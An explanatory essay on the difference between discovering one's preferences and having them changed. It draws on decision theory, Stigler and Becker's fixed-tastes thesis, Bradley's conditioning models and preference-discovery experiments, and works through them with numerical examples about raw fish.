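# Learning what one prefers and having one's preferences changed

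## What it is to learn a preference and what it is to change one

People sometimes come to want something because they learn a fact about it, such as that a restaurant buys its fish fresh, or about their own tastes, such as that they enjoy raw fish when they had assumed they would not. At other times they learn nothing new, and their tastes themselves change. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have studied the difference between learning what one prefers and having one's preferences changed, largely in separate literatures and with conflicting terminology. The difference matters for understanding a person's past. Someone who now likes raw fish missed a pleasure each time they turned it down if they would have enjoyed it then, but missed nothing if they would have disliked it.

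### Preference and utility

A preference is a mental state of wanting one thing more than another, which under suitable conditions guides choice. Some economists deny that preferences are mental states, and their denial has important consequences. *Preferences*, Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations. They rank one thing against another from a particular person's point of view, so someone can prefer tea to coffee whether or not tea is the better drink.

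Economists write preferences down as numbers. The utility of an outcome is a number that is higher the more a person wants that outcome, so that someone prefers X to Y exactly when X has the higher utility for them. Most choices have uncertain results, though, and for those decision theorists use expected utility, an average over the possible results in which the likelier ones count for more:

$$EU(A)=\sum_{s} P(s)\times U(A,s)$$

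On the standard theory, a rational chooser takes the act with the highest expected utility, EU(A) = Σₛ P(s)U(A,s). Here A is an act, such as eating the fish, and s ranges over the ways the world might be (the fish is fresh, the fish is bad). P(s) is the probability the chooser gives to each, and U(A,s) is the utility of what happens if they do A and the world is that way. P represents the chooser's beliefs and U represents their wants, so a person can stop preferring an act because their beliefs or their wants have changed.

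Almost nobody cares which of two lottery tickets they get until they learn that one carries the winning number, and then they strongly prefer that one. This preference is derived, because they hold it on the basis of a more basic preference (for winning) and a belief (that this ticket wins). A fundamental preference, or taste, does not rest on another preference together with a belief. Strohmaier and Messerli (2024), in *Preference Change*, a short philosophical introduction to the subject, argue that some preferences must be fundamental. If every preference rested on another, the chain of reasons would either go on for ever or come round in a circle. A finite mind cannot store an endless chain, and a circle justifies nothing. It would be odd, for example, to prefer philosophy to finance because one prefers thought to money, and thought to money because one prefers philosophy to finance.

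Even a fundamental preference can change when a person learns a fact. Strohmaier and Messerli describe an outgoing person who learns from a letter that someone they loved has died, and who then loses the taste for company. The news is no reason to like parties less, but it acts on the person more as a blow would. So showing that somebody learned something does not show that their tastes stayed the same.

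One also can't tell from the content of a preference whether it is fundamental. Believers who want both to do good and to obey God can differ in which preference is fundamental. Some want to obey God because they think he commands what is good, while others want to do good because they think God commands it.

### Stale sushi, rain and mustard

Lang and van der Torre's *From Belief Change to Preference Change* gives three small cases that separate a change of belief from a change of taste. In one, a diner wants the sushi on a plate, then learns that the cook made it with old fish and no longer wants it. There are four possible situations, since the fish may be fresh or stale and the diner may eat or abstain. Both before and after the news, the diner likes eating fresh sushi best, abstaining next, and eating stale sushi least. The news changes which situation the diner thinks is likely. The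 diner judges eating the sushi by the more plausible of the two situations in which they eat it, which was the best of the four before the news and is the worst after it. In a footnote, Lang and van der Torre explain that the probabilities change but the utilities of the consequences do not, so the expected utility of eating falls.

In another case, somebody wants to go for a walk on a fine afternoon, and it starts to rain. The world has changed, and the person was not mistaken about it. As before, their ranking stays the same, with a walk in the sun above staying in, and staying in above a walk in the rain. In both the sushi and the rain cases, the person learns something about the outside world, which can change their derived preferences without changing their tastes.

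Preference change happens when a fundamental preference itself becomes different. For example, a person grows tired of their favourite brand of mustard and starts to like another one better, without learning anything new about either. Gaining a taste where there was none, or losing one, is also preference change.

These verdicts depend on how finely one describes the options, as Lang and van der Torre admit. If the only options are "eat" and "do not eat", the diner's preference did change. It counts as fixed only if the description also mentions freshness. Their example of Alice, who is looking for a flat, is harder. She cares more about price than quality until she wins ten million dollars in a lottery, and then she cares more about quality. They leave open whether the world changed or Alice's tastes did, since that depends on whether one's model counts Alice as part of the world. It looks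 more like a change in a derived preference, because price presumably mattered to her only while money was short, but the story doesn't rule out that wealth changed her tastes.

In a preference update, a person corrects a belief about their own tastes while the tastes stay the same. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, report that one of the three had never eaten celeriac and believed she would dislike it, then tried it and discovered that she likes it. She learned a fact about herself, which she could not have found in a cookbook. They distinguish this kind of learning from learning about objective circumstances, and note that the economists Braga and Starmer had already named the first "value learning" and the second "institutional learning". The celeriac example is weak evidence of a preference update, because the story would sound the same if the first mouthful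 had created the liking.

### One plate of raw fish

One example can illustrate all three events. Anna, Ben and Clara each refuse a plate of raw fish and later accept one. Refusing is worth 0 to each of them.

Anna likes raw fish and knows it. Fresh fish is worth +10 to her and bad fish −20, and she puts the chance that the fish on offer is fresh at 0.2. Eating it has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−20) = −14, so she refuses. Then she learns that the kitchen buys from the boat every morning. She raises her probability to 0.9, the expected utility of eating rises to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = +7, and she orders the fish.

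Ben is sure that the fish is fresh, but he has never eaten it raw and does not know whether he would like it. He thinks there is a 0.3 probability that he would like it and a 0.7 probability that he would dislike it. Eating it would be worth +10 to him if he liked it and −5 if he didn't, so its expected value is 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, and he refuses. A friend talks him into one bite, he finds that he likes it, and eating it is now worth +10 to him.

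Ben might not have needed the friend. A trial meal of raw fish has an expected utility of −0.5 for him, but if he expects one more chance to eat it, the trial also has a 0.3 chance of leading to a later meal worth 10, an expected gain of 3. Cooke (2017), in *Preference discovery and experimentation*, formally models choosers like this, who learn the utility of a thing by consuming it and so weigh the experience itself against what they will learn from it.

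Clara is certain about both the fish and her own tastes. She correctly believes that she dislikes raw fish, which has a value of −5 for her. Later something changes her, perhaps an illness, and the value rises to +10.

| | Belief about the fish | Belief about own taste | Taste for fresh raw fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.2 fresh, then 0.9 | correct throughout | +10 throughout |
| Ben | sure it is fresh | 0.3 that he likes it, then certain | +10 throughout |
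| Clara | sure it is fresh | correct throughout | −5, then +10 |

Anna and Ben do the same arithmetic, because the formula works equally well whether the unknown is the state of the fish or the state of Ben's palate. Classing a preference update as learning about the world for that reason obscures the fact that Ben's unknown is the very thing that changes in Clara. Ben's past refusals were sensible given his doubts, but each left him 10 worse off than accepting would have, whereas each of Clara's left her 5 better off.

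The waiter sees Anna, Ben and Clara each refuse the fish and then order it. He could have told Anna apart from the others by guaranteeing the fish on her first visit, since she would have accepted and they would not. Ben and Clara are harder to tell apart. Ben might take a free sample where Clara would refuse it, but that shows only that Ben is in doubt. A man with exactly Ben's doubts who would have hated the fish would make the same choices as Ben until one of them tasted it.

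### What has to be true before the bite

If Ben learned that he liked raw fish, he must already have liked it before he tasted it, and his belief about his preference must have been wrong. Clara's story is true only if she really disliked the fish before. If Ben neither liked nor disliked raw fish beforehand, he didn't find out that he liked it, even if it felt that way to him.

When Ben first tries raw fish and likes it, the bite may have revealed a liking he already had or created a new one. The fact that he would have liked raw fish had he tried it a year earlier doesn't settle which happened, because this would also be true if any first bite would have made him like it.

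The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three ways in which preferences can be incomplete, meaning that they do not yet rank two things against each other. Sometimes the gap can close in only one way, because the person has an underlying full ranking that they can reach by observation, introspection or inference. Sometimes it can close in several ways, and nothing settles the outcome in advance. And some gaps may never close, as when a person cannot say whether the loss of the pyramids would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Ben's bite was a discovery only if his gap could close in one way. If a different sauce or different company would have left him with a lasting dislike, he had nothing definite to discover.

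All this assumes the mentalist reading, on which preferences are states of mind that help to cause choices. On the behaviourist reading, the word "preference" only describes the choices. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson set out to remove utility, which economists widely thought unmeasurable, from economics and to work from observable choices alone. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) distinguishes that research programme from the bolder claim that preferences just are patterns in choice behaviour. Those who make the bolder claim confine it to economics, so an economist who accepts it can still mean a state of mind when she tells a waiter that she prefers red wine to white.

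If the behaviourists are right, Ben had no hidden preference to learn about. On their view, his preference changed by definition when he went from avoiding raw fish to choosing it, so his case is the same as Clara's. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025), in *A Theory of Preference Discovery*, conclude from a formal model that people's choices will eventually settle but need not settle on what they truly prefer. Behaviourists cannot make this claim, because they define preferences as patterns of actual choice.

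Beck sets out two standard arguments against the behaviourists. The first is that choices also depend on beliefs. Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi after mistaking it for avocado, and anyone who infers that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will make bad predictions about what Sam eats next. Likewise, Anna's first refusal did not show that she disliked raw fish. The second is that economists treat preferences as causes, saying that people choose things because they prefer them. If the preference is the choice, then "she ordered the falafel because she prefers vegetarian food" means only that she ordered it because she ordered it. Hausman also criticises defining preferences by choices, in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*.

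The behaviourist reading still has philosophical defenders, among them Thoma, Vredenburgh and Clarke. Choices are the main evidence economists have, and the reading lets them avoid taking sides on how the mind works. Beck replies that functionalism does this equally well. Functionalists identify a mental state by its causes and effects, whatever it consists of, so an economist can treat preferences as real states and leave the underlying mechanisms to psychologists.

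The argument from belief seems decisive against inferring Anna's tastes from her orders, because it shows that a person's preferences can differ from their choices. It doesn't show that Ben, who had never tasted raw fish, already had a preference about it. Mentalists can say that he may have had a hidden preference, but they still have to show that he did.

### "Update" and "revision"

The word "update" has nearly the opposite sense in the logic of belief change, which concerns how a reasoner should alter beliefs in response to new information. *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (Katsuno and Mendelzon, 1992) uses "update" for bringing beliefs into line with a world that has changed, and "revision" for taking in new information about a world that has not changed.

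The survey chapter *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) explains the contrast with a basket that holds either an apple or a banana. If you learn that it does not hold a banana, you revise your belief and conclude that it holds an apple. If you instead learn that somebody has just removed any banana that was there, you consider each possibility separately. A basket that held the banana is now empty, and a basket that held the apple still does, so you conclude that it holds "an apple or nothing". The correct conclusions differ even though there is now no banana in the basket in either case.

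Lang and van der Torre therefore classify the stale sushi example as revision and the rain example as update. In their terms, Ben's "preference update" is a revision, because he corrects a belief about a taste that has not changed. Clara performs an update, since she has to keep track of a taste that has changed. Hansson, by contrast, uses "preference revision" for a change in the preferences themselves.

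Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, point out that belief revision can work in a changing world as long as the truth of the propositions involved does not vary with time. "Ben disliked raw fish in March" is such a proposition, because nothing that happens to Ben in April can change whether it is true. So a bite in April could correct his belief about March even if his tastes drift, provided that the bite is evidence about his tastes in March. He cannot tell from the bite alone whether it is. *An Abductive Framework For Computing Knowledge Base Updates* makes the general point that a reasoner of any kind usually cannot judge from new evidence alone whether the world has changed or the earlier belief was wrong.

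### Four views

The economists Stigler and Becker held that tastes are stable and the same in everyone, so a change in information, prices or income must explain both Ben's switch and Clara's. According to the discovered preference hypothesis, which the economist Charles Plott proposed in 1996, Ben had the taste all along and discovered it through experience. Those who think that people construct their preferences say that he had no stored answer and formed one when the plate was in front of him; *Constructing Stable Preferences* describes the idea that preferences already exist as a simplifying assumption of economics. Autonomy theorists care less about whether a taste is old or new than about how the person acquired it, and they would want to know what happened to Clara.

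## The view that tastes are fixed and only information changes

Clara used to dislike raw fish and now enjoys it. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) urge economists not to explain this by saying that her taste has changed, as most people would. The Latin title means "there is no disputing about tastes". Stigler and Becker take this to mean that nobody argues about tastes for the same reason nobody argues about the Rocky Mountains, which stay where they are and are the same for everyone. People usually take it to mean that an argument has to stop once it comes down to a difference in taste.

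If tastes are fixed, prices and incomes must explain any difference in behaviour. Stigler and Becker use both words broadly, so that skill, past consumption and information all affect what a thing really costs someone. They admit that nobody can prove their thesis directly and ask economists to judge it by how much it explains. That standard supports a weaker conclusion than "tastes never change", because an economist who looks for a hidden cost whenever behaviour changes may often find one, even if there is none in Clara's case.

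### Music, heroin and fashion

In Stigler and Becker's theory, people do not get utility directly from the goods they buy. A household combines goods with time and skill to produce the things it really wants, which they call commodities:

$$U=U(Z_1,\ldots,Z_m),\qquad Z_i=f_i(X_i,t_i,S,Y_i)$$

Here $Z_i$ is the amount of a commodity, such as the enjoyment of music, and the function $f_i$ gives how much of it a person produces from goods $X_i$, time $t_i$, skill $S$ and other inputs $Y_i$. The function $U$ represents tastes and never changes. The enjoyment of music has no market price because nobody sells it, but producing it takes time and money. Its shadow price is the cost of producing one more unit.

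The economist Alfred Marshall thought that hearing good music tends to strengthen the taste for it. Stigler and Becker think that it builds skill instead. Suppose that an hour of listening costs someone £12 in lost wages. As a beginner she gets 2 units of enjoyment from the hour, so each unit costs her £6. After years of practice she gets 6 units from an hour, and each costs £2. She now consumes more musical enjoyment because it has become cheaper for her, and she wants it no more than she did before. Their formula for the shadow price at age $j$ has one further term:

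$$\pi_j=\frac{w}{MP_j}-A_j$$

In this formula $w$ is the hourly wage, $MP_j$ is the enjoyment that one more hour yields, and $A_j$ is the value of the listening time she will save later because listening now adds to her skill. The last term implies that young people have more reason to listen, since they have more years in which to use the skill, and that the habit may weaken in old age, when keeping up the skill is no longer worthwhile. We could not predict this from "she came to like music" alone. Stigler and Becker similarly explain why economic development changes the habits of the young more than those of the old. Older people have skills that suit the old ways, and too few years left to make learning new ones worthwhile.

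For heroin, the commodity is euphoria. Each use reduces the user's capacity to get euphoria from the drug later, so past use makes euphoria more expensive. Suppose one dose used to give 10 units of euphoria and now gives 4. The user settles for 8 units, which now takes two doses. Heroin use has doubled, although euphoria has fallen and the taste for it is unchanged. Use rises like this only if demand for euphoria is inelastic, meaning that the user cuts back on it very little when its price rises. Stigler and Becker therefore hold that inelastic demand produces the addiction, whereas people commonly suppose that the addiction makes demand inelastic. They infer that heavier penalties for dealers would mostly make heroin users poorer without reducing their use much.

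In fashion, the commodity is social distinction. A person's distinction is $R_i=D_i+h_i$, where $D_i$ comes from their social surroundings and $h_i$ from their own efforts. When the neighbours buy this year's coat, $D_i$ falls, and a person has to make more effort to keep the same level of distinction, perhaps by buying the coat too. This would explain why people follow fashion mainly in things that others can see and do not last long. There are fashions in clothes but not in pistons, and more in furniture than in housing.

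In all these cases, Stigler and Becker attribute to skills, capacities or surroundings what others would attribute to tastes. They acknowledge that they have "partly translated 'unstable tastes' into variables in the household production functions". A liking for Mozart is not a taste in their sense, because the taste is for musical enjoyment and Mozart is one way of getting it. The liking is not quite a derived preference either, since the practised listener has gained an ability and not just a belief. The thesis that tastes are fixed is therefore less bold than it sounds, because it allows much more than information to change.

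The music example is convincing because there is evidence of the skill apart from the hours spent listening. A practised listener can follow a fugue and a beginner can't, though both may want the same thing from a concert. Treating Clara the same way would mean saying that she always wanted tasty food and that her illness made her better at getting it from raw fish. Unless someone can measure that ability apart from what she eats and enjoys, this only renames her change of taste. The claim that tastes are alike across people has even weaker support. Stigler and Becker concede that they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

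### Bradley's three models

The philosopher Richard Bradley approaches the thesis by asking which parts of a model of a person must be able to change for it to explain changes in the person's preferences. He compares three answers in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009). All three represent a person by two functions, the probability p(X) that the person assigns to a statement X and the desirability v(X), which is how much they want X to be true.

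In classical conditioning, only the person's information changes. They become certain of some statement E, and their new probability for any X is the old probability of X given E:

$$p^*(X)=p(X\mid E)$$

The star marks the value after the change. Anna's initial probability that the fish was fresh was 0.2. Suppose she also gave probability 0.2 to the kitchen having bought from the boat, and that her probability that the fish was fresh was 0.9 if the kitchen had and 0.025 if it had not. These probabilities are consistent, since 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.2. When she becomes certain that the kitchen buys from the boat, her probability that the fish is fresh rises to 0.9, and the value of eating it rises to +7, as before.

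Often people learn something without becoming certain of it. Anna might half-hear the waiter say "boat" in a noisy room, and come to think it 0.8 likely that the kitchen buys from the boat. Classical conditioning on "the kitchen buys from the boat" cannot represent this, because it would raise the probability of that statement to 1. It also cannot represent Anna later coming to doubt what she had once been certain of. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule. It uses a partition, which is a list of possibilities $A_1,\ldots,A_n$ of which exactly one is true:

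$$p^*(X)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}p(X\mid A_i)\,p^*(A_i)$$

To find the new probability of X, one multiplies the old probability of X given each possibility by the new probability of that possibility, then adds the results. Anna's new probability that the fish is fresh is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.025 × 0.2 = 0.725. The expected utility of eating is then 0.725 × 10 + 0.275 × (−20) = +1.75, so she orders the fish, but with much less enthusiasm than if she had heard the waiter clearly. Bradley counts this model as allowing changes in a person's prior beliefs as well as in their information. The person's fundamental desires stay fixed, as in classical conditioning, so neither model can represent Clara, who was right about the fish and about her own tastes throughout.

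Generalised conditioning allows desires to change too. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, gives Bradley's rule for the new desirability of X as

$$v^*(X)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[v(XA_i)+v^*(A_i)-v(A_i)\big]\,p^*(A_i\mid X)$$

The term $v(XA_i)$ is how desirable it was before the change that X and $A_i$ should both be true. The difference $v^*(A_i)-v(A_i)$ is how much more, or less, the person now wants $A_i$. The last factor is the new probability of $A_i$ given X. If the person wants each $A_i$ exactly as much as before, the differences are all zero, and what remains is an ordinary expected utility with new probabilities. If instead their beliefs stay the same and only their desires change, the rule simplifies to

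$$v^*(X)=v(X)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[v^*(A_i)-v(A_i)\big]\,p(A_i\mid X)$$

Suppose a friend used to invite Clara to a sushi bar, and she valued such an evening at −1. She thought there was a 0.6 probability that she would eat raw fish if she went. Then her taste changes, and the value she places on eating raw fish rises by 15, from −5 to +10, while the value of not eating it stays the same. The evening is now worth −1 + 15 × 0.6 = +8 to her, so she accepts. A change in how much she values one thing has changed how much she values something that might lead to it, in proportion to how likely it is to do so.

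The rule requires that the person's preferences on the supposition that a given $A_i$ is true do not change, a condition Bradley calls rigidity. If Clara would have chosen soy sauce over lemon had she been made to eat raw fish, she must still choose soy sauce now. If her illness had reversed that preference too, one would need a finer partition that distinguished fish with soy sauce from fish with lemon. Grüne-Yanoff notes that a suitable partition always exists, whatever the person believed and wanted before and after. The model can therefore represent any change, so it predicts nothing until someone says in advance which desires will change.

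It also leaves some changes unsettled. Grüne-Yanoff imagines a diner who prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese, and who then comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. To stay consistent, she has to change at least one other preference, and she could do so in three ways. Chinese could move to the top, Afghan could move to the bottom, or the whole order could be reversed. Bradley's rule does not pick one. In an earlier paper, *The kinematics of belief and desire* (2007), he had argued that preference change involves judgement and making up one's mind, and is not the mechanical result of fixed desires and new information. On that view, we should expect a formula to leave the diner with something to decide, but the formula then cannot explain why she decided as she did.

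### Can information explain every change?

Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, doubt that new information can explain every change in preference. They describe a capitalist who survives a plane crash and then devotes his life to charity, and a racist who gives up his racism after bonding with a neighbour of another race. The capitalist presumably learned how easily he could die, and the racist what his neighbour was like, but Dietrich and List find it hard to believe that these lessons account for the whole change.

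They suggest that a person can start to care about features of an option that they already knew about. In their model, an option x has a position $x_j$ on each of several dimensions, and only the dimensions in some set S motivate the person at a given time:

$$u_S(x)=\sum_{j\in S}v_j(x_j)$$

The function $v_j$ gives the value of each position on dimension j. For example, a man chooses wine by price and sweetness alone. A cheap, sweet wine scores 3 for price and 2 for sweetness, for a total of 5, and an oaky wine scores 2 and 1, for a total of 3. He knows that the second wine is oaky, but this doesn't affect his preference. Later it does, and oak adds 6 to the second wine's score and nothing to the first's, so he now prefers the oaky wine by 9 to 5, though he has learned nothing new about either wine. Dietrich and List add that features can also stop mattering. Someone who grows rich may stop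 caring about poverty without forgetting any fact about it.

Defenders of fixed tastes can reply that the man always had a taste for oak and had not been paying attention to it, since the functions $v_j$ are the same before and after. Dietrich and List later accepted that their model can be read this way, with stable preferences over the options as the person perceives them, and thought psychology might have to decide between the two readings. So their wine example shows that preferences between bottles can change without any new belief about the bottles, but not that a fundamental preference changed.

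Dietrich and List have a stronger objection to the general strategy of defending fixed tastes by describing the options in such detail that every change looks like the discovery of some fact. On this account, the capitalist always had a fixed ranking of very detailed lives, and the crash taught him which of them his choices were likely to lead to. But then, before the crash, he must have had a preference about each of these lives and a probability for each of the ways his choices might turn out. None of the relevant probabilities could have been zero, because conditioning cannot raise a probability from zero, so he could not simply have failed to think of a life of charity. And if he went back and forth between business and charity, he would need a new discovery each time. They conclude that keeping the simple assumption about tastes requires attributing an implausibly large number of beliefs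 to people. Bradley likewise replied to Stigler and Becker that the changes of belief needed to keep tastes fixed may be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace, and no better supported by evidence.

Defenders of fixed tastes can reply that a change in taste could be used to explain anything a person does. Stigler and Becker call unstable tastes a "convenient crutch" for economists whose analysis has got stuck, and they want explanations that follow known rules, such as that people buy less of something when its price rises. Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015) prove in *Prices versus preferences* that if the amount a person buys of one good differs in every period, then shifts in the taste for that good alone can account for any finite record of prices and purchases. The person's purchases could then never refute the claim that their taste for that good had changed.

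But Adams and colleagues also show that a consumer with changing tastes behaves exactly like one with fixed tastes who faces suitably altered "virtual" prices. Stigler and Becker's shadow prices are often just as hard to observe, so their theory can also fit almost any behaviour if they choose those prices after seeing it. Both sides therefore need evidence beyond purchases. For Stigler and Becker, this might be a measure of musical skill. Adams and colleagues limit themselves to the smallest changes in taste that will explain the data. They applied the method to British tobacco purchases from 1980 onwards and found that the taste for tobacco weakened more among more educated groups. They had expected tastes to change because people had become more aware of the harms of smoking. To the extent that this awareness made people smoke less, it changed their derived preferences, while their fundamental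 preference for staying healthy may have stayed the same.

Strohmaier and Messerli point out that power and generality cannot favour a theory of fixed tastes, because a model in which tastes may change includes the model in which they never do as a special case. The advantage of fixed tastes is simplicity, and the euphoria story loses some of that simplicity by adding a hidden commodity and an assumption about demand. They also argue that if preferences are mental states that the nervous system realises, and heroin interferes with the nervous system, it would be surprising if heroin never altered a fundamental preference. They expect that brain damage, growing up and pregnancy sometimes alter fundamental preferences too.

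This argument makes changes of taste likely in general, but it does not show that a particular heroin user's tastes changed. Stigler and Becker can agree that heroin alters the brain and say that it does so by reducing the user's capacity for euphoria, as their model assumes. Refuting them would require showing that the drug changed how much the user wants euphoria, or something else, and not only how much euphoria a dose gives. The clinical evidence on drugs bears on that question, unlike the mere fact that drugs can affect the brain.

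### The letter

Defenders of fixed tastes can often find some new information just before a change of preference, but that doesn't show that only the person's beliefs changed. In Strohmaier and Messerli's counterexample, a letter about a death changes the recipient's tastes. But the same letter could also keep someone at home purely by changing their beliefs.

Suppose Dora and Emil each receive such a letter, telling them that a friend has died. Dora went to parties to see her friend. A party was worth +8 to her if the friend was there and −2 if not, so after the letter the value of going falls to −2 and she stays at home. Her preference for going out was derived from her wish to see the friend and her belief that the friend would be there. The letter removed that belief, which gave her a reason to stop going. Emil liked parties for the company, and they were worth +8 to him whether or not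 his friend came. After the letter they are worth −2 to him. The news caused him to stop liking company but gave him no reason to, because no belief about parties connects the news to the change.

In Bradley's terms, a change in Dora's probabilities is enough to explain why she stays at home, and classical conditioning can represent that change. Emil's case requires generalised conditioning, with a new probability that his friend is alive and a new desirability for company. Even then, the model has two separate changes and does not represent that one caused the other.

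One way to tell Dora and Emil apart is to see how each responds if the letter turns out to be a mistake. Dora should want to go to parties again as soon as she believes her friend is alive, because she has her reason for going back. Emil might go on avoiding company for months, which would be good evidence that the letter had changed more than his beliefs. If he recovered at once, the evidence would be less clear, because relief, like grief, can change a person suddenly.

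Stigler and Becker could try to explain Emil without a change of taste by saying that grief has made him worse at enjoying himself. He wants enjoyment as much as ever, but an evening in company now gives him very little. That may be true of some bereaved people, who go to a party hoping to feel better and feel nothing. This explanation keeps Emil's tastes fixed, but it contradicts the claim that only his information changed, because he has lost a capacity. It also does not fit bereaved people who know they could still enjoy the party but no longer want to.

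## The view that people discover tastes they already have

Ben refused raw fish because he did not know that he liked it. Fixed tastes alone cannot explain his mistake, since a person whose tastes never change might still know them perfectly. Plott (1996), in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*, added that people begin partly ignorant of their own preferences and "acquire an understanding of what they want through a process of reflection and practice". According to his discovered preference hypothesis, each person has coherent preferences all along, but haste and bias can lead them to choose against those preferences in unfamiliar situations. With enough experience and enough at stake, their choices come to match their preferences.

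Plott was defending the economists' model of rational choice against a growing list of anomalies, or patterns of choice that the model rules out. For example, people often demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it. If his hypothesis is right, many anomalies are beginners' errors and should fade with practice, and some do. Delaney and colleagues cite experiments by van de Kuilen and Wakker on the Allais paradox, in which many people choose between lotteries in ways that are inconsistent with maximising expected utility. Repeating the choices reduced these violations when people saw how their choices turned out, but not when they got no feedback.

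Practice can improve choices without teaching people anything about their tastes, though. Suppose a woman would sell a jar of honey for as little as £3 and enters an auction in which the lowest asking price wins the sale and the seller receives the second-lowest. She asks for £5 because she expects to haggle, loses the sale, sees how the auction works and asks for £3 the next time. Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, would call this institutional learning, because she has learned how the auction works. If she had instead tasted the honey and found that she wouldn't sell it for less than £6, that would be value learning. An anomaly that fades with practice is therefore evidence of people discovering their tastes only if institutional learning cannot explain the fading.

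The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected to the hypothesis in a published comment on Plott's chapter. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, reports that Kahneman criticized Plott for using psychology to explain mistakes while treating rational choice as if it needed no explanation. Kahneman compared this to a science of vision that explained only illusions. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue to distance, and the same cue helps them judge distances correctly on a clear day. Similarly, whatever makes people choose badly at first may also influence their later, consistent choices, so consistency alone is weak evidence that they have found their true preferences.

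### An experiment with invented fruit

Researchers can't directly observe a person's true tastes and compare them with that person's choices, so Delaney and colleagues assigned tastes to their participants. In February 2018 they recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and 646 completed the experiment. Each played a shopper who could buy bread and ten fruits with made-up names. A unit of bread always earned 65 points, and a thousand points were worth a dollar. For each shopper, the software randomly drew a fixed value between 50 and 80 points for each fruit and kept it hidden. The shopper saw only a starting guess, which was the true value plus or minus a random error. After she bought one unit of a fruit, the software showed her its true value from then on.

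Each unit of bread or fruit cost one unit of income. Shoppers had either 3 or 6 units to spend per round, a lifetime of 10 or 20 rounds, and starting guesses that were wrong by up to 25 or up to 49 points. On average, each fruit was available in either a quarter or a half of the rounds.

A shopper reverses a choice if she buys more of one fruit than another and later, when both are on offer again, does the opposite. Reversals became rarer as the game went on, though the decline appears only when Delaney and colleagues leave out the first five rounds, when shoppers have few earlier choices to contradict. Some of the inconsistency was plain error. In 21% of choices, shoppers knew the value of what they bought and knew they could have had something better, though the difference was usually under 10 points.

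Shoppers with 20 rounds had seen nearly all the goods by the end, but had tried only about 87% of them on average. Half of these shoppers tried everything, compared with 16% of those with 10 rounds. A shopper loses nothing by leaving a bad fruit untried, so a better measure is whether they had tried every fruit worth more than bread. By the end, 58% of shoppers with 20 rounds had done so, compared with 26% of those with 10. In their last round, shoppers with 20 rounds earned 95.4% of the points they could have earned had they known every value, and those with 10 earned 90.7%.

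Three-quarters of the shoppers with 20 rounds bought nothing new in the last five. Someone who has stopped trying new fruit will choose consistently whether or not she knows her tastes. She might buy bread every time and never learn that a fruit is worth 78 points, not the 55 she first guessed. Delaney and colleagues say it is a mistake to infer, as economists sometimes have, that people whose choices are stable have no tastes left to discover.

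Shoppers also became too pessimistic about what they had not tried. Suppose two fruits are each worth 70 points, and a shopper first guesses 80 for one and 60 for the other, so her errors average zero. She buys the fruit she guessed at 80, learns that it is worth 70, and never buys the other because bread looks better. Her average error is now −5, because she has corrected only the guess that was too high. In the experiment, the average error over all goods was close to zero in the first round and about −2 after 20 rounds. For fruits still untried by then, it was about −15.

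Delaney and colleagues stored the hidden values in the software before the first round, so their shoppers had something to discover. The experiment shows how people would behave if they had to discover their tastes, but not that people have tastes for celeriac or raw fish before they try them. The software could have made up each fruit's value at the moment of purchase, choosing at random among the values that fitted the starting guess. Shoppers would still have reversed their early choices, settled down and neglected some fruits, and nobody could have told the difference from their purchases. But there would have been no fact about the value of an untried fruit, so nobody could have been too pessimistic about it.

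### Why sensible people stop tasting

In Delaney and colleagues' 2025 theory, people leave tastes undiscovered even if they plan ahead and make no errors, because trying something new means giving up something else. When Ben's only alternative was to eat nothing, one later chance to eat raw fish was enough to make trying a plate worthwhile.

Now suppose that he can always have a soup worth +4. A trial plate of raw fish has an expected value of −0.5, which is 4.5 less than the soup. He thinks there is a 0.3 chance that he will like the fish, in which case each later plate would be worth 6 more than soup. Each later chance to eat it therefore adds an expected gain of 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. He needs at least three later chances to justify the trial, because two would add only 3.6. If he expects to be offered raw fish only twice more, he should have the soup, even though he may then never find out whether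 he likes the fish.

The theory predicts that people are less likely to learn their taste for things that are rare, expensive or seem worse than the alternatives. They are also less likely to learn if they are poor, impatient, averse to risk or short of time. These predictions assume that people have to consume a minimum amount of something to learn anything about their taste for it. If an atom of apple on the tongue were enough, as Delaney and colleagues put it in an earlier version, trying things would cost almost nothing and people would learn all their tastes. The minimum is large for a house, a job or a marriage, so people may be especially ignorant of their tastes in these.

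People may also fail to learn their tastes for individual things that they always try together. A diner who has only had raw fish with wasabi, and values the combination at +6, can't tell whether the fish is worth +10 and the wasabi −4 or the other way round until she tries one of them alone. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) extends this to platforms that choose what their users see together. In its model, users learn their tastes more slowly when a platform favours popular combinations, and faster when it breaks up combinations that usually occur together.

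### Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?

In *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden offered a rival explanation of why anomalies fade. Their "shaping" hypothesis is that people adjust their valuations towards the prices they see. Traders in one market would then come to value things similarly because they had all followed the same price, not because each had found out what they wanted.

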